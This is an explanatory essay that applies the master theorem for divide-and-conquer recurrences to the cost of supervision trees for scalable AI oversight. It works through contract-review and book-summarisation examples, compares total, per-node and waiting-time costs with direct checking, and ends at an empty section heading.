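# Does splitting a task recursively keep the cost of overseeing AI affordable? The master theorem applied to supervision trees

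## What is a supervision tree, and which costs does it have?

A supervision tree is a method for checking a piece of work that is too large for one person to judge. Someone splits the work into parts and keeps splitting them until each piece is small enough for a person to judge on its own. The judgements then combine, level by level, into a verdict on the whole. AI safety researchers have proposed such trees as an answer to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too long or difficult for their supervisors to evaluate directly.

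Whether such a tree is practical depends partly on how much work it takes. Splitting makes each judgement easier, but it also creates more of them, and somebody has to read the partial answers and combine them. Divide-and-conquer algorithms, which solve a large problem by solving smaller versions of it, involve the same trade-off. The master theorem, a standard result in computer science, describes how their total work grows with the size of the problem. The same arithmetic applies when the work is a person's reading time.

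The need for such a method is growing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that people must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with each new generation of models. Checking diligently does not seem to be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and looked through outputs but missed silent defects because none of their checks produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The most extreme cases are tasks that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do such a task nor take in enough of it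 to judge someone else's attempt.

### A contract, split twice

Suppose an AI system has drafted a 160-page supply agreement, and a company wants to know whether it can safely sign. A lawyer is the *overseer*, the person (or trusted stand-in) whose checking effort counts as the cost.

The lawyer splits the agreement into four parts of 40 pages (price and delivery, liability, intellectual property, and termination), then splits each part into four pieces of 10 pages. The question about the whole agreement is the *root* of the tree. The questions about the 10-page pieces are its *leaves*, the tasks that the lawyer judges directly. Every task in the tree is a *node*. A node's *depth* is the number of splits between it and the root, so the root has depth 0 and the leaves have depth 2. A leaf question might be whether these 10 pages cap the supplier's liability, and at what sum. Such questions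 could come from the 41 categories of legal risk in *ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts.

*Task size*, written n, is a stated measure of how much there is to check. Here it is the number of pages, but it could also be the number of clauses or risk questions. The choice matters because a contract can double in pages without adding any new kind of risk.

The *fan-out*, a, is the number of subtasks into which a task splits, and the *shrink factor*, b, is how many times smaller each subtask is than the original task. Both are 4 in this example only because the parts do not overlap, though they often should. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers, with subtasks that cover attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Parts of a contract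 also interact, since a definition on page 3 can change what a promise on page 130 means. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a paper on auditing automated contract analysis, warns that clause-by-clause treatment can miss key information. A careful lawyer might therefore add a fifth subtask at each split for the passages that refer to one another. If those passages fill a quarter of the pages, the fan-out rises to 5 while the shrink factor stays at 4.

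That leaves the *local cost*, f(n): the overseer's effort at one node, which covers splitting the task, reading the subanswers and combining them. An illustrative estimate in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) allots 8.25 hours to the review of 99 legal answers, or five minutes each. At that rate the lawyer spends 20 minutes on four subanswers. Allow another 10 minutes for splitting the task and writing up the result, and assume that a leaf takes three minutes a page. Every node then costs half an hour, and the four-way tree has these computed totals:

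| Depth | Nodes | Pages per node | Minutes per node | Minutes at this depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 160 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 (leaves) | 16 | 10 | 30 | 480 |
| Whole tree | 21 | | | 630 |

The whole tree takes ten and a half hours. *Direct checking*, in which one overseer examines the whole task without splitting it, would take eight hours at the same three minutes a page, if a lawyer could keep 160 pages in mind at that pace. So the tree saves no effort here, and its only benefit is that nobody has to judge more than ten pages, or four short answers, at once.

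The local cost also depends on who splits the task. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which a model divides the task and fills in the subanswers it is confident about. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the subanswers, so the human raters mostly reviewed its answers. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a single model that splits tasks, solves the pieces and also evaluates whether the delegated work succeeded. An overseer of such a system does less at each node or visits fewer nodes, but the subtasks still form a tree.

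This all assumes that the task splits well. OpenAI states two conditions for this, that a person can identify smaller components of a task and that a person can do very small instances of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that these conditions fully hold for the research tasks that matter most to AI safety. Some subtasks still require judgements on which experts disagree, much as two lawyers might disagree about whether an indemnity is reasonable, however short it is. They also think it is difficult to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. Four reports of "probably fine" are much less reassuring if all four rest on the same guess about which country's law applies. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the main task, but they consider how far that is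 true an open question.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Christiano and colleagues turned the tree into a way of training AI. In *amplification*, an overseer answers a hard question by putting subquestions to copies of a model. Given a question, a human expert H thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets an answer from the model X, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times before answering the original question. They write Amplify^H(X) for the human and the copies of the model working together. At the start X answers at random, so the human is effectively working alone.

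*Distillation* means training the model to give the amplified answer by itself, without the subquestions. The improved model then assists the human in the next round, where the human can take on slightly larger questions. In the contract example, a model that has learned to judge ten-page pieces helps the lawyer judge 40-page parts. Once it has learned to judge those, it helps with the whole agreement. Each round contains only one level of splitting, and Christiano and colleagues discard the hierarchy after training. The trained model may reach its answers in an entirely different way.

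HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version, in which the copies are perfect. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a person who can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The person can therefore consult copies, who can consult copies of their own, and so on without end.

Nobody in HCH thinks for long. Each person gets a short, fixed time, and whatever the tree achieves beyond one person's reach comes from the number of people in it. A thought experiment from a research non-profit, in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, gives a sense of the scale. You have 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can call on another 100, the tree contains 10,101 people and uses about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a year of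 full-time work. One more level brings it to about 250,000 hours. (Both totals are computed.)

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

A proposal can be cheap by one measure and ruinous by another, so it helps to keep the measures apart.

*Effort over the whole tree*, written T(n), is the overseer's total time across all nodes. For the contract, it is the ten and a half hours in the table. The master theorem describes T(n).

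*Effort per answer actually checked* is the time spent at a single node, which is half an hour for the contract, however long the contract is. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the two measures. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A typical book gave about 200 leaves and about 20 nodes directly above them. People wrote or compared summaries at sampled nodes, and models filled in the rest. Wu and colleagues estimated that a person would need more than 12 hours to read a whole book and about another hour to summarise it, and that collecting human data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example.

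That is a large saving per answer, but it doesn't show that the whole tree saves time. A fiftieth of 13 hours is about 16 minutes. If a person did every node at that rate, some 225 nodes would take nearly 60 hours, more than four times as long as reading and summarising the book. These calculated figures are on the high side, since the ratio was over 50. Wu and colleagues considered using people for the whole tree but dismissed it as "prohibitively expensive".

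The developer collects the *human labels needed to train a model* up front, so that work is spread over every later use. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to that program. A lawyer answering them at five minutes each would have needed between 500 and 2,000 hours. That is far too much work for one contract but perhaps reasonable for 10,000, although Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more queries. These figures don't measure how much of the tree a trained model can safely take over.

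*Waiting time* is the total time of the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. In the contract tree, 16 lawyers can work on all the leaves at once and reach a verdict in an hour and a half, while one lawyer needs ten and a half hours. Ought's thought experiment removes the wait by assuming that the copies are so fast that you see their answers immediately.

In real trees, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence can be much longer than the tree's depth suggests. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* contrasts recursion, where people call on others who call on others, with iteration, where one person works briefly and leaves notes for the next. Sixteen half-hour sessions take eight hours of work either way, but with iteration the last person starts after seven and a half hours. Some tasks are hard to do in parallel. The course notes *AGISF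 Week 4* give the example of sorting a list, which needs a minimum number of sequential steps. In the book-summary work, Wu and colleagues kept the story coherent by giving the model its earlier summaries from the same level before it wrote the next one, so the longest chain ran through all 200 or so leaves. A fast model gets through such a chain easily, but a team of people would notice the delay.

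### Two meanings of "tractable"

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the cost of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A manager who calls a review tractable means that the company can afford the hours. Neither implies the other. A review that took n³ minutes would pass the computer scientist's test and need about 68,000 hours for the 160-page contract. One that took 2^(n/20) minutes would fail that test, because the exponent itself contains n, and yet would need little more than four hours. At 400 pages it would need over 17,000. (All of these figures are computed.)

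People have to be able to do the work of overseeing AI now, and because tasks keep getting larger, it also matters how quickly that work grows. In a supervision tree, it can grow too quickly. OpenAI says that piecing together the solutions to its toy problems by hand would take "exponentially much effort", which is part of the case for distillation. With a fixed fan-out of two or more, the number of nodes always grows exponentially with the *depth* of the tree, but not necessarily with the *size* of the task. That depends on how many extra levels a larger task needs, which is very few if every split makes the pieces several times smaller.

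### Writing the cost down

The total effort of a regular tree obeys one equation:

T(n) = a T(n/b) + f(n)

The effort of checking a task of size *n* is the effort of checking *a* subtasks, each *b* times smaller, plus the overseer's own effort in splitting the task and combining the results. *T* appears on both sides of the equation because every subtask is the root of a smaller tree. An equation that defines a quantity in terms of smaller cases of itself is called a *recurrence*. It also needs a stopping point, which for the contract is *T*(10) = 30 minutes, the time for one leaf.

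The numbers in the table are calculated from the bottom up. A 40-page part takes 4 × 30 + 30 = 150 minutes, and the whole agreement takes 4 × 150 + 30 = 630. Adding the fifth subtask, on passages that refer to one another, raises the local cost of each split by five minutes because there is one more answer to read. A part then takes 5 × 30 + 35 = 185 minutes, and the agreement takes 5 × 185 + 35 = 960, or 16 hours. One extra subtask at each split therefore increases the total time by more than half, and the nine additional leaves account for 270 of the 330 extra minutes.

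The recurrence comes from the analysis of algorithms. Christiano and colleagues do not write the overseer's effort in this form, so applying it to a supervision tree is a derivation. The derivation holds only to the extent that every split produces the same number of equal parts and the overseer visits every node once and makes no mistakes. Under those assumptions, the master theorem gives the growth of T(n) directly from a, b and f(n), so there is no need to add up the levels.

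## What do the three cases of the master theorem predict for total checking effort?

The totals for the supply agreement came from working through the tree from the leaves to the root. Adding up the effort in the same tree one level at a time leads to the master theorem. As tasks get larger, how the overseer's time is divided among the levels depends on whether each level takes more effort than the level above it, the same amount, or less.

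### Adding up the levels

We measure task size in leaves. A leaf has size 1, and the 160-page agreement, which splits into 16 ten-page pieces, has size 16.

Each split multiplies the number of nodes by a and divides their size by b. At depth i there are therefore a^i nodes of size n/b^i, and the overseer spends f(n/b^i) on each of them. The splitting stops at size 1, after log_b n splits (the number of times you can divide n by b before reaching 1). The total is

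T(n) = f(n) + a f(n/b) + a² f(n/b²) + … + (number of leaves) × T(1)

For the agreement, this is 30 + 4 × 30 + 16 × 30 = 630 minutes, as before.

The number of leaves is a^(log_b n), which equals n^(log_b a). The second form shows more clearly how the number of leaves grows with the task. The power log_b a is called the *critical exponent*. When the fan-out equals the shrink factor, the exponent is 1, and doubling the task doubles the number of leaves. With the lawyer's fifth subtask for cross-references, the exponent is log_4 5, or about 1.16, and doubling the task multiplies the number of leaves by about 2.24.

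Suppose the effort spent at each node is proportional to a power of its task size, n^s. If s is 0, every node takes the same effort, and if s is 1, a node takes twice as much effort when its task is twice as large. Each level down has *a* times as many nodes, and each node takes 1/b^s as much effort, so the effort per level changes by a factor of a/b^s. Northeastern University's *Notes on the Master Theorem* derive the whole theorem for this form of local effort from this one ratio.

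If the ratio is above 1, each level takes more effort than the one above it, and the leaves account for a fixed share of the total however deep the tree is. With a ratio of 4, for example, all the levels above the leaves together add at most a third to the effort spent on the leaves. If the ratio is below 1, the root dominates. With a ratio of ½, everything below the root takes less effort in total than the root itself. If the ratio is 1, every level takes the same effort, and the total is the effort for one level times the number of levels. The ratio equals 1 when b^s = a, that is, when s is the critical exponent.

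### The theorem

The general statement allows any local cost, not only a power of n. It uses three standard symbols for growth. For large n, O(g) means at most some constant times g, Ω(g) means at least some constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. Offner (2025), in *A Best Possible General Form of the "Master Theorem" for Divide-and-Conquer Recurrences*, gives the textbook version, in which a ≥ 1 and b > 1 are constants, f(n) is positive for large n, and ε stands for some positive number:

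| Case | Condition on the local cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf-heavy | f(n) = O(n^(log_b a − ε)) | Θ(n^(log_b a)) |
| Balanced | f(n) = Θ(n^(log_b a)) | Θ(n^(log_b a) × log n) |
| Root-heavy | f(n) = Ω(n^(log_b a + ε)), and a f(n/b) ≤ c f(n) for some constant c < 1 and all large n | Θ(f(n)) |

The result goes back to *A General Method for Solving Divide-and-Conquer Recurrences* (Bentley, Haken and Saxe, 1978), a Carnegie Mellon report that became a journal paper in 1980. Until then, people looked up such recurrences in tables, each covering only particular functions f. The report's "unifying method" is to divide f(n) by n^(log_b a) and see whether the quotient shrinks like a power of n, grows like one, or does neither. The name "master theorem" came later, from the 1990 textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*.

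Their examples include two methods of multiplying large matrices (square grids of numbers), which show why the critical exponent matters more than the fan-out. The obvious method splits the job into eight multiplications of half the size, which gives an exponent of 3. Strassen's method uses seven, which lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Having one fewer subtask at each split makes the tree about five times smaller after 12 levels (computed). Pan's method creates 143,640 subproblems at each split, but each is 70 times smaller, so the total work grows slightly more slowly still, with an exponent of about 2.795.

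The extra requirement in the root-heavy case, a f(n/b) ≤ c f(n), is the *regularity condition*, which means that each level takes at most a fixed fraction of the work of the level above. *Recurrences and Master Theorem* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, proves that this condition implies the Ω condition beside it. The Ω condition does not imply regularity. Northeastern University's notes include a counterexample by a student, Antonyi Ganchev, in which every task splits into two halves and the local work alternates between n³ and n² from one level to the next. At n = 2,048 the root is on an n² level and takes about 4.2 million units of work, while the whole tree takes about 2.3 billion, nearly 550 times as much (computed). Similarly, if a director spent an hour signing off two reports that the deputies had spent months reconciling, the director's hours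 would be a very poor guide to the total effort of the review.

Some levels of local checking effort, f(n), fit none of the three cases. The leaf-heavy and root-heavy cases require f(n) to differ from n^(log_b a) by a factor of at least a small power of n, and a logarithm is not enough. Offner's example is n^(log_b a)/log n, for which the extended theorem in Yap's *A Real Elementary Approach to the Master Recurrence and Generalizations* (2011) gives a total of n^(log_b a) × log log n. If f(n) is instead n^(log_b a) × log n, the total is n^(log_b a) × (log n)². Bentley and colleagues covered this second example in 1978, but the basic textbook version of the theorem leaves it out. The Akra–Bazzi method, a generalisation that also handles unequal parts, has no such gaps. The gaps hardly matter for planning a review, because even with a million leaves, log log n (to base 2) is only about 4.3.

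### Where the overseer's time goes

Translated into oversight, each case is a different kind of review. The supply agreement can serve as an example of all three, depending on what the lawyer does at each node. (All the figures are computed.)

If the lawyer only reads four short answers and writes up a result, the review is leaf-heavy, with the leaves taking 480 of the 630 minutes. Better write-up templates could save part of the other 150 minutes, but reading the ten-page pieces faster saves more. For longer agreements, the leaves' share settles at about three quarters, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of pages.

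Suppose instead that the lawyer doesn't trust the short answers and rereads all the pages beneath a node before signing off on it. At three minutes a page, the root takes 480 minutes, the four parts take 120 minutes each, and the 16 leaves take 30 minutes each. Each level requires one complete reading of the agreement, which takes 8 hours, so the review is balanced and its three levels take 24 hours. An agreement four times as long would have one more level and need four readings of 32 hours each, or 128 hours in total. The review time would rise by a factor of 5.3 rather than 4 because the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the agreement's length.

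The root-heavy case arises when most of the effort goes into combining the answers. Suppose the question is whether any two pages of the agreement contradict each other. Checking within the ten-page pieces means comparing 720 pairs of pages. Combining the pieces into parts adds 2,400 pairs whose pages lie in different pieces, and combining the parts at the root adds 9,600 pairs whose pages lie in different parts. The person at the top must therefore make about three quarters of the comparisons, so delegating the parts to colleagues barely helps.

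The checking effort at each node depends largely on what the subtasks return. If they return verdicts of a fixed length, the effort stays constant. If they return reports that grow in proportion to the material they cover, the effort grows in proportion to n. It can grow faster than n if the question is about how the parts relate to each other.

### A tree with six levels of splitting

A larger example shows how much total effort can differ between the cases. A task of size 4,096 with a shrink factor of 4 gives a tree of depth 6, since 4,096 = 4⁶, with seven levels including the root. The table gives the computed total effort for four fan-outs, first when checking each node takes one unit of effort and then when it takes as many units as the size of the node's task.

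| Fan-out a | Critical exponent | Leaves | Total if f(n) = 1 | Total if f(n) = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5,461 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64 | 127 | 8,128 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,096 | 5,461 | 28,672 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 262,144 | 299,593 | 520,192 |

When the local checking effort is constant, the total depends heavily on the fan-out. If a unit is five minutes of an overseer's time, the total is 35 minutes for a = 1, about 10½ hours for a = 2, 455 hours for a = 4, and almost 25,000 hours for a = 8, which is more than 12 years of full-time work. A task four times as large adds one level to the tree, which raises the total from 7 to 8 units for a = 1, doubles it for a = 2, and raises it to almost 2.4 million units for a = 8.

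When the local checking effort grows with n, the fan-out makes much less difference at the low end. With a = 2, the root accounts for 4,096 of the 8,128 units, so the tree is root-heavy. With a = 4, each of the seven levels takes 4,096 units. The leaves account for more than half of the total only with a = 8, where they take 262,144 of the 520,192 units.

When a document is split into four subtasks, each a quarter of its size, they cover everything exactly once. Eight subtasks of that size cover each passage twice. This duplication happens again at every split, so each leaf-sized piece receives 64 separate judgements on average. A smaller overlap compounds in the same way. Adding a fifth subtask at each split, like the lawyer's, would raise the total with f(n) = 1 from 5,461 to 19,531 units.

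With a fan-out of 2, half of the material drops out at each split, and the leaves cover only 1/64 of the document. In general, when the subtasks are pieces of a document and nobody reads more than a small piece, total checking effort can grow more slowly than the document only if a growing share of the document goes unread. Someone then needs a good reason to believe that the unread part is fine.

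### What limited attention implies

So far the local checking effort could be anything. Proposals for scalable oversight limit it, because they split the task to fit one person's limited attention. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The overseer looks at small parts of the document as needed and never takes in the whole. The hope is that the subquestions depend on smaller and smaller parts until each needs only isolated facts.

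If every node must fit one person's attention, f(n) cannot exceed some constant C, however large n is. C also limits the fan-out. If C is half an hour, as in the contract example, the lawyer has time for at most four subanswers.

If the local checking effort is constant, s = 0 and each level takes a times as much total effort as the level above it. For any fan-out a above 1, the critical exponent log_b a is positive, so n^(log_b a) outgrows the constant local effort. The tree is therefore leaf-heavy, and total checking effort grows as n^(log_b a).

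This also follows without the theorem. A tree in which every split produces at least two subtasks has fewer than twice as many nodes as leaves, so the total is less than 2C times the number of leaves. The total also grows at least in proportion to the number of leaves, since every leaf takes some time. The growth rate depends only on the fan-out and the shrink factor, so a better way of combining answers or a faster write-up doesn't change it.

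The exception is a fan-out of 1, where the overseer follows a single path from the root to one leaf. The critical exponent is then 0, so constant local effort falls under the balanced case and the total grows as log n. Bentley and colleagues' first example, binary search, has this form. It finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of the list. Some oversight protocols are designed to achieve the same saving, but the overseer then needs a reason to trust the branches that nobody visits.

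The blog post *The cost of breaking things down and putting them back together* extends the theorem by analogy to the human work of writing software, where f(n) stands for design and integration. It instead emphasizes f(n) as the most important term, because its growth decides which of the three cases applies, and mentions that people tend to think less about it. That is a useful reminder for a software project in which integration gets harder as the program grows. For an overseer with a fixed attention span, f(n) can't keep growing, so a fan-out above 1 is enough to determine which case applies, and f(n) affects only the constant factor.

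Work on language models offers a close parallel, with a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, corresponding to human attention. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a long text into k equal chunks, splits those again, and calls the model only on leaves that fit its window. A fixed program does the splitting and most of the combining. The paper gives the cost as T(n) = k T(n/k) plus a combining cost that does not depend on n, and proves that the total is at most proportional to n. This is the leaf-heavy case with a = b. The cost here is for running a model rather than for anyone's time, but the structure is the same.

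Roy and colleagues also conclude that splitting into two takes the least effort when the effort of combining is proportional to the number of chunks. This advice would not carry over to a human overseer. They minimise an upper bound that allows for rounding up the depth of the tree, which can multiply the number of leaves by up to k. When the depth needs no rounding, the number of leaves is the same for every k, and wider splits leave fewer intermediate answers to read. A task with 4,096 leaves produces 8,190 answers to read with two-way splits, 5,460 with four-way splits and 4,368 with sixteen-way splits (computed). As long as the answers fit within the overseer's attention, wider splits reduce the reading somewhat, though never by more than a factor of two.

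If the local cost grows with the task, a large enough tree contains nodes that nobody can handle, and they are at the top. Suppose that a person can manage 100 units and that f(n) = n. In the tree of size 4,096, the nodes at depths 0, 1 and 2 need 4,096, 1,024 and 256 units each, so all of them are over the limit. With a fan-out of 4, these are only 21 of the 5,461 nodes, but they account for 43% of the effort. With a fan-out of 2, they are seven nodes and account for 88% of the effort. (These figures are computed.) A root-heavy tree is therefore a poor fit for scalable oversight, even when its total looks modest, because most of the effort is in nodes that are too large for a person to check.

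The obvious remedy is to split the combining step as well. In the search for contradictions, the lawyer at the root had to compare 9,600 pairs of pages. A colleague could instead compare one ten-page piece with another, which covers 100 pairs. Comparing each of the 16 pieces with every other takes 120 comparisons. At half an hour each, they add 60 hours to the original ten and a half. These comparisons also form a tree. To compare two blocks of text, you cut each into four and compare every quarter of one with every quarter of the other, which gives 16 subtasks on blocks a quarter of the size. The critical exponent is therefore log_4 16 = 2.

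Splitting the combining step thus makes every node small enough for a person to check, but the total effort still grows as n², now at the leaves instead of the root. Roy and colleagues avoid this in their pairwise tasks because the model only classifies each chunk, and a program then does the pairing without further model calls. A lawyer could do the same only if a short label for each clause is enough to reveal a contradiction.

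### Constant factors and wrong answers

The theorem gives a growth rate, not a number of hours. Yap defends this convention by arguing that conclusions about growth rates are more robust, since they don't depend on implementation details. For someone paying overseers, those details can determine which way of splitting a task takes less time. Suppose the task of size 4,096 is split either with a fan-out of 2 and nodes that take an hour each, or with a fan-out of 4 and nodes that take a minute each. The computed totals are 127 hours for the first tree and 91 for the second, so the tree that grows faster takes fewer hours. For a task four times as large, the computed totals are 255 and 364 hours, so it takes more. Real reviews may have only two or three levels of splitting, so the constants matter at least as much as the exponent.

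The unit of cost is also a choice. *Position* (2025), which calls for this kind of analysis of systems built from language models, takes one run of a model as the basic operation and makes its cost proportional to input length times model size. It also requires that the model be capable of each operation it performs. A count of overseer hours needs a similar condition, because a node should count as half an hour only if the overseer can answer its question in that time.

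More seriously, T(n) is the same whether the answers are right or wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) studies how reliability changes in a recursive tree, assuming that errors are independent and that one error anywhere spoils the result. In one example, every task splits into three, each leaf is right 55% of the time, and each combining step is right 90% of the time. The final answer is right 15% of the time after one level of splitting and 0.3% of the time after two. Careful overseers would do far better at each node, but even if every node in the tree with 5,461 nodes were right 99.9% of the time, the whole tree would be free of errors only about 0.4% of the time (computed). Aksu's remedy is to add checks at every node, and f(n) does not yet include the time those checks take.

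## When does a tree take less effort than checking the whole task directly?

For a large enough task, a supervision tree saves effort if its total effort grows more slowly than the effort of having one person check everything directly. The fan-out and the shrink factor determine how fast the tree grows. A third number, k, describes how fast the effort of direct checking grows with the size of the task.

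### The break-even rule

Suppose direct checking takes effort proportional to n^k. Doubling a document's length then doubles the effort if k is 1 and quadruples it if k is 2. Suppose also that the effort at each node of the tree has a fixed limit and that the fan-out is above 1. The tree's total effort then grows as n^(log_b a).

Now make the task b times larger. Direct checking takes b^k times as much effort. The tree gains one level, which multiplies its leaves, and roughly its total, by a. The tree therefore grows more slowly than direct checking exactly when

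a < b^k

The condition a < b^k is the same as log_b a < k. If a equals b^k, the effort for the tree and for direct checking grows at the same rate, and constant factors determine which is smaller. If a is larger, the tree takes more effort once the task is large enough, however quick each node is.

With a shrink factor of 4, the rule gives these computed values:

| Growth of direct effort | Break-even fan-out | Direct effort for 4,096 leaves |
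|---|---|---|
| n | 4 | 4,096 |
| n^1.5 | 8 | 262,144 |
| n² | 16 | 16,777,216 |

At one unit of effort per node, the lawyer's fifth subtask raised the total for a tree of this size to 19,531 units. That is almost five times the effort of direct checking if direct effort is proportional to length, but less than a thirteenth of it if direct effort grows as n^1.5.

If the effort at each node has no fixed limit, it must also grow more slowly than n^k, because otherwise the root alone takes as much effort as checking the whole task directly. Strassen's matrix multiplication meets both conditions because its fan-out of 7 is below the break-even value of 8 and combining the results takes about n² steps, compared with n³ for the obvious method.

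When the parts divide up the text, a equals b, and the condition holds only if k is above 1. At k = 1, the tree and direct checking are both linear. Checking the leaves then means reading the whole text once, and splitting and combining add more work. The tree can save time only if people read short passages faster per page than long ones.

### Why direct checking can grow faster than the text

There are two reasons why k might be above 1. The first is that readers forget things. Someone on page 130 of a contract may have to look up a definition from page 3, and this happens more often in longer contracts. Splitting the text can remove some of that effort without losing anything. The second is that the task itself involves connections between distant passages. Splitting removes the effort of checking these too, but only because nobody checks them any more.

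In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) sort tasks by how the information or work they require grows with the length of the input. The information needed to find one phrase in a long text stays constant as the text grows. Labelling and counting all the entries in a dataset takes work proportional to its length, and a task about nearly all *pairs* of entries takes work proportional to the square of its length. They argue that the amount of text a model can handle depends on the kind of task.

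A contract of 100 clauses has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of clauses that might conflict. If ten lawyers take ten clauses each, each lawyer can check 45 pairs, for a total of 450. At a minute per pair, this takes 7.5 hours, compared with 82.5 hours for checking every pair. The split comfortably satisfies the break-even rule, since a is 10 and b² is 100. But the lawyers check only 9% of the pairs, so they would miss a conflict between clause 5 and clause 90, for example.

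Somebody could compare the other 4,500 pairs when combining the ten reports. The tree then becomes root-heavy, like the earlier search for contradictory pages, with 91% of the comparisons at the top. (These figures are computed.)

Splitting the root's comparisons into small jobs still leaves the total effort growing as n², because each split produces b² subtasks, which is the break-even fan-out for k = 2. If conflicts might involve three clauses at a time, k is 3 and each split produces b³ subtasks. So if nobody can rule out any combination of passages in advance, the effort for a tree that covers them all grows as fast as the effort for direct checking.

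A tree can take less effort than a direct check when some comparisons make others unnecessary. Merge sort, which Offner uses as an opening example, splits a list into halves, sorts each half and merges the results. Merging takes effort proportional to the length of the list. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, but merge sort sorts the list with fewer than 10,000 comparisons (computed). It can skip most pairs because if A comes before B and B before C, then A must come before C. Consistency between clauses does not follow this rule, since clause 5 may fit with clause 40, and clause 40 with clause 90, while clauses 5 and 90 contradict each other.

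Short labels can also replace comparisons. In Roy and colleagues' system, a model classifies passages and a program then pairs them up. They report that it scored 28.6 percentage points higher on a pairwise task than a system in which the model writes its own code for splitting the text, and that it was 6.2 times faster.

Knowing which of the contract's clauses affect each other would help. If each clause depends on at most three others, no more than 300 pairs need checking. The contract's cross-references identify some of these pairs, but they miss clauses that set different notice periods without mentioning each other. A careful lawyer most wants to find conflicts of this kind.

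### What people's time cost in the book study

Wu and colleagues timed people summarising and comparing passages from novels, so we can check the rule against their measurements.

An average book was split into about 200 leaves, each a passage of about 600 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), or roughly 450 words. About 20 nodes above them each combined 10 to 13 leaf summaries, and higher nodes each combined up to eight summaries. The trees usually had three levels above the leaves, so a typical book would have about three nodes on the second of these levels and one at the top, or about 224 nodes in total (computed).

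Wu and colleagues set fixed limits on the work at each node. They capped every summary at 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the level, and asked people to judge a summary only against the text directly below it, which for higher nodes meant other summaries. They wanted to let people look up the original passages when the summaries were confusing, but decided against it, partly because it would have made the job harder. Occasional lookups would have added little time, but routinely rereading everything would have turned the tree into the balanced kind.

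About 89% of the tree's nodes were leaves. The fan-out roughly equalled the shrink factor, so the total effort should grow in proportion to the book's length, as it does for someone who reads the whole book. Which approach takes longer therefore depends on the constant factors.

At a leaf, people needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries that a model had written. Across all levels, writing one summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, as did a set of three comparisons. The tree totals below are computed for 224 nodes:

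| What people do | Minutes per node | Hours per book |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two summaries at every node, at leaf speed | 4 | 15 |
| Write every summary, at leaf speed for the leaves | 6.5 at leaves, 10 to 15 above | 26 to 28 |
| Write every summary, at the lower general timing | 10 | 37 |
| Write every summary, at the upper general timing | 15 | 56 |
| Read and summarise the book directly | no tree | over 13 |

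Writing every summary in the tree thus takes two to four times as long as doing the job directly. Comparing summaries throughout the tree takes less time than writing them, but it isn't clearly faster than direct checking. A person who has spent 12 hours reading a book needs little extra time to compare two summaries of it, so direct comparison might take a little over 12 hours, against 15 for the tree. The 15-hour estimate is probably low, because nodes above the leaves involve more reading.

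Most of the extra time goes into writing the leaf summaries. Reading 200 leaf passages takes a little over eight hours, less than the 12 hours for reading a whole book, though the books behind the two figures may have differed in length. Writing 200 leaf summaries, which only serve to help other people write further summaries, takes 13 hours, compared with one hour for a single summary of the whole book.

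The reported saving of more than 50 times is consistent with these totals because it is measured per labelled example, and each example was a single sampled node. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 such labels, people could have written direct summaries of at most 2,000 books. If people had instead completed every node in each book's tree, 100,000 nodes would have covered only about 450 books (computed).

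The number of questions also matters. Someone who has read a book can answer ten questions about it with little more effort than one, but a tree built around a question has to be rebuilt for the next. Wu and colleagues tried building such trees with their models by attaching a question to every node, and found that it took a lot of work for that reason. An ordinary summary tree can be reused for any question, but it loses details that nobody knew would matter. In a sample of 100 questions, the trees built around the question gave 29 correct answers and the summary trees gave 10.

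The book summaries also lost connections between passages, as the ten groups of clauses did. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about mysteries, where a detail turns out to be important much later, and about love or resentment that builds up through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. A person who spent the 13 hours on the whole book would have a better chance of noticing these, and the tree doesn't offer that chance at any of the levels of effort in the table. Quality also fell towards the top of the tree, as errors from lower levels added up.

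### When direct checking fails

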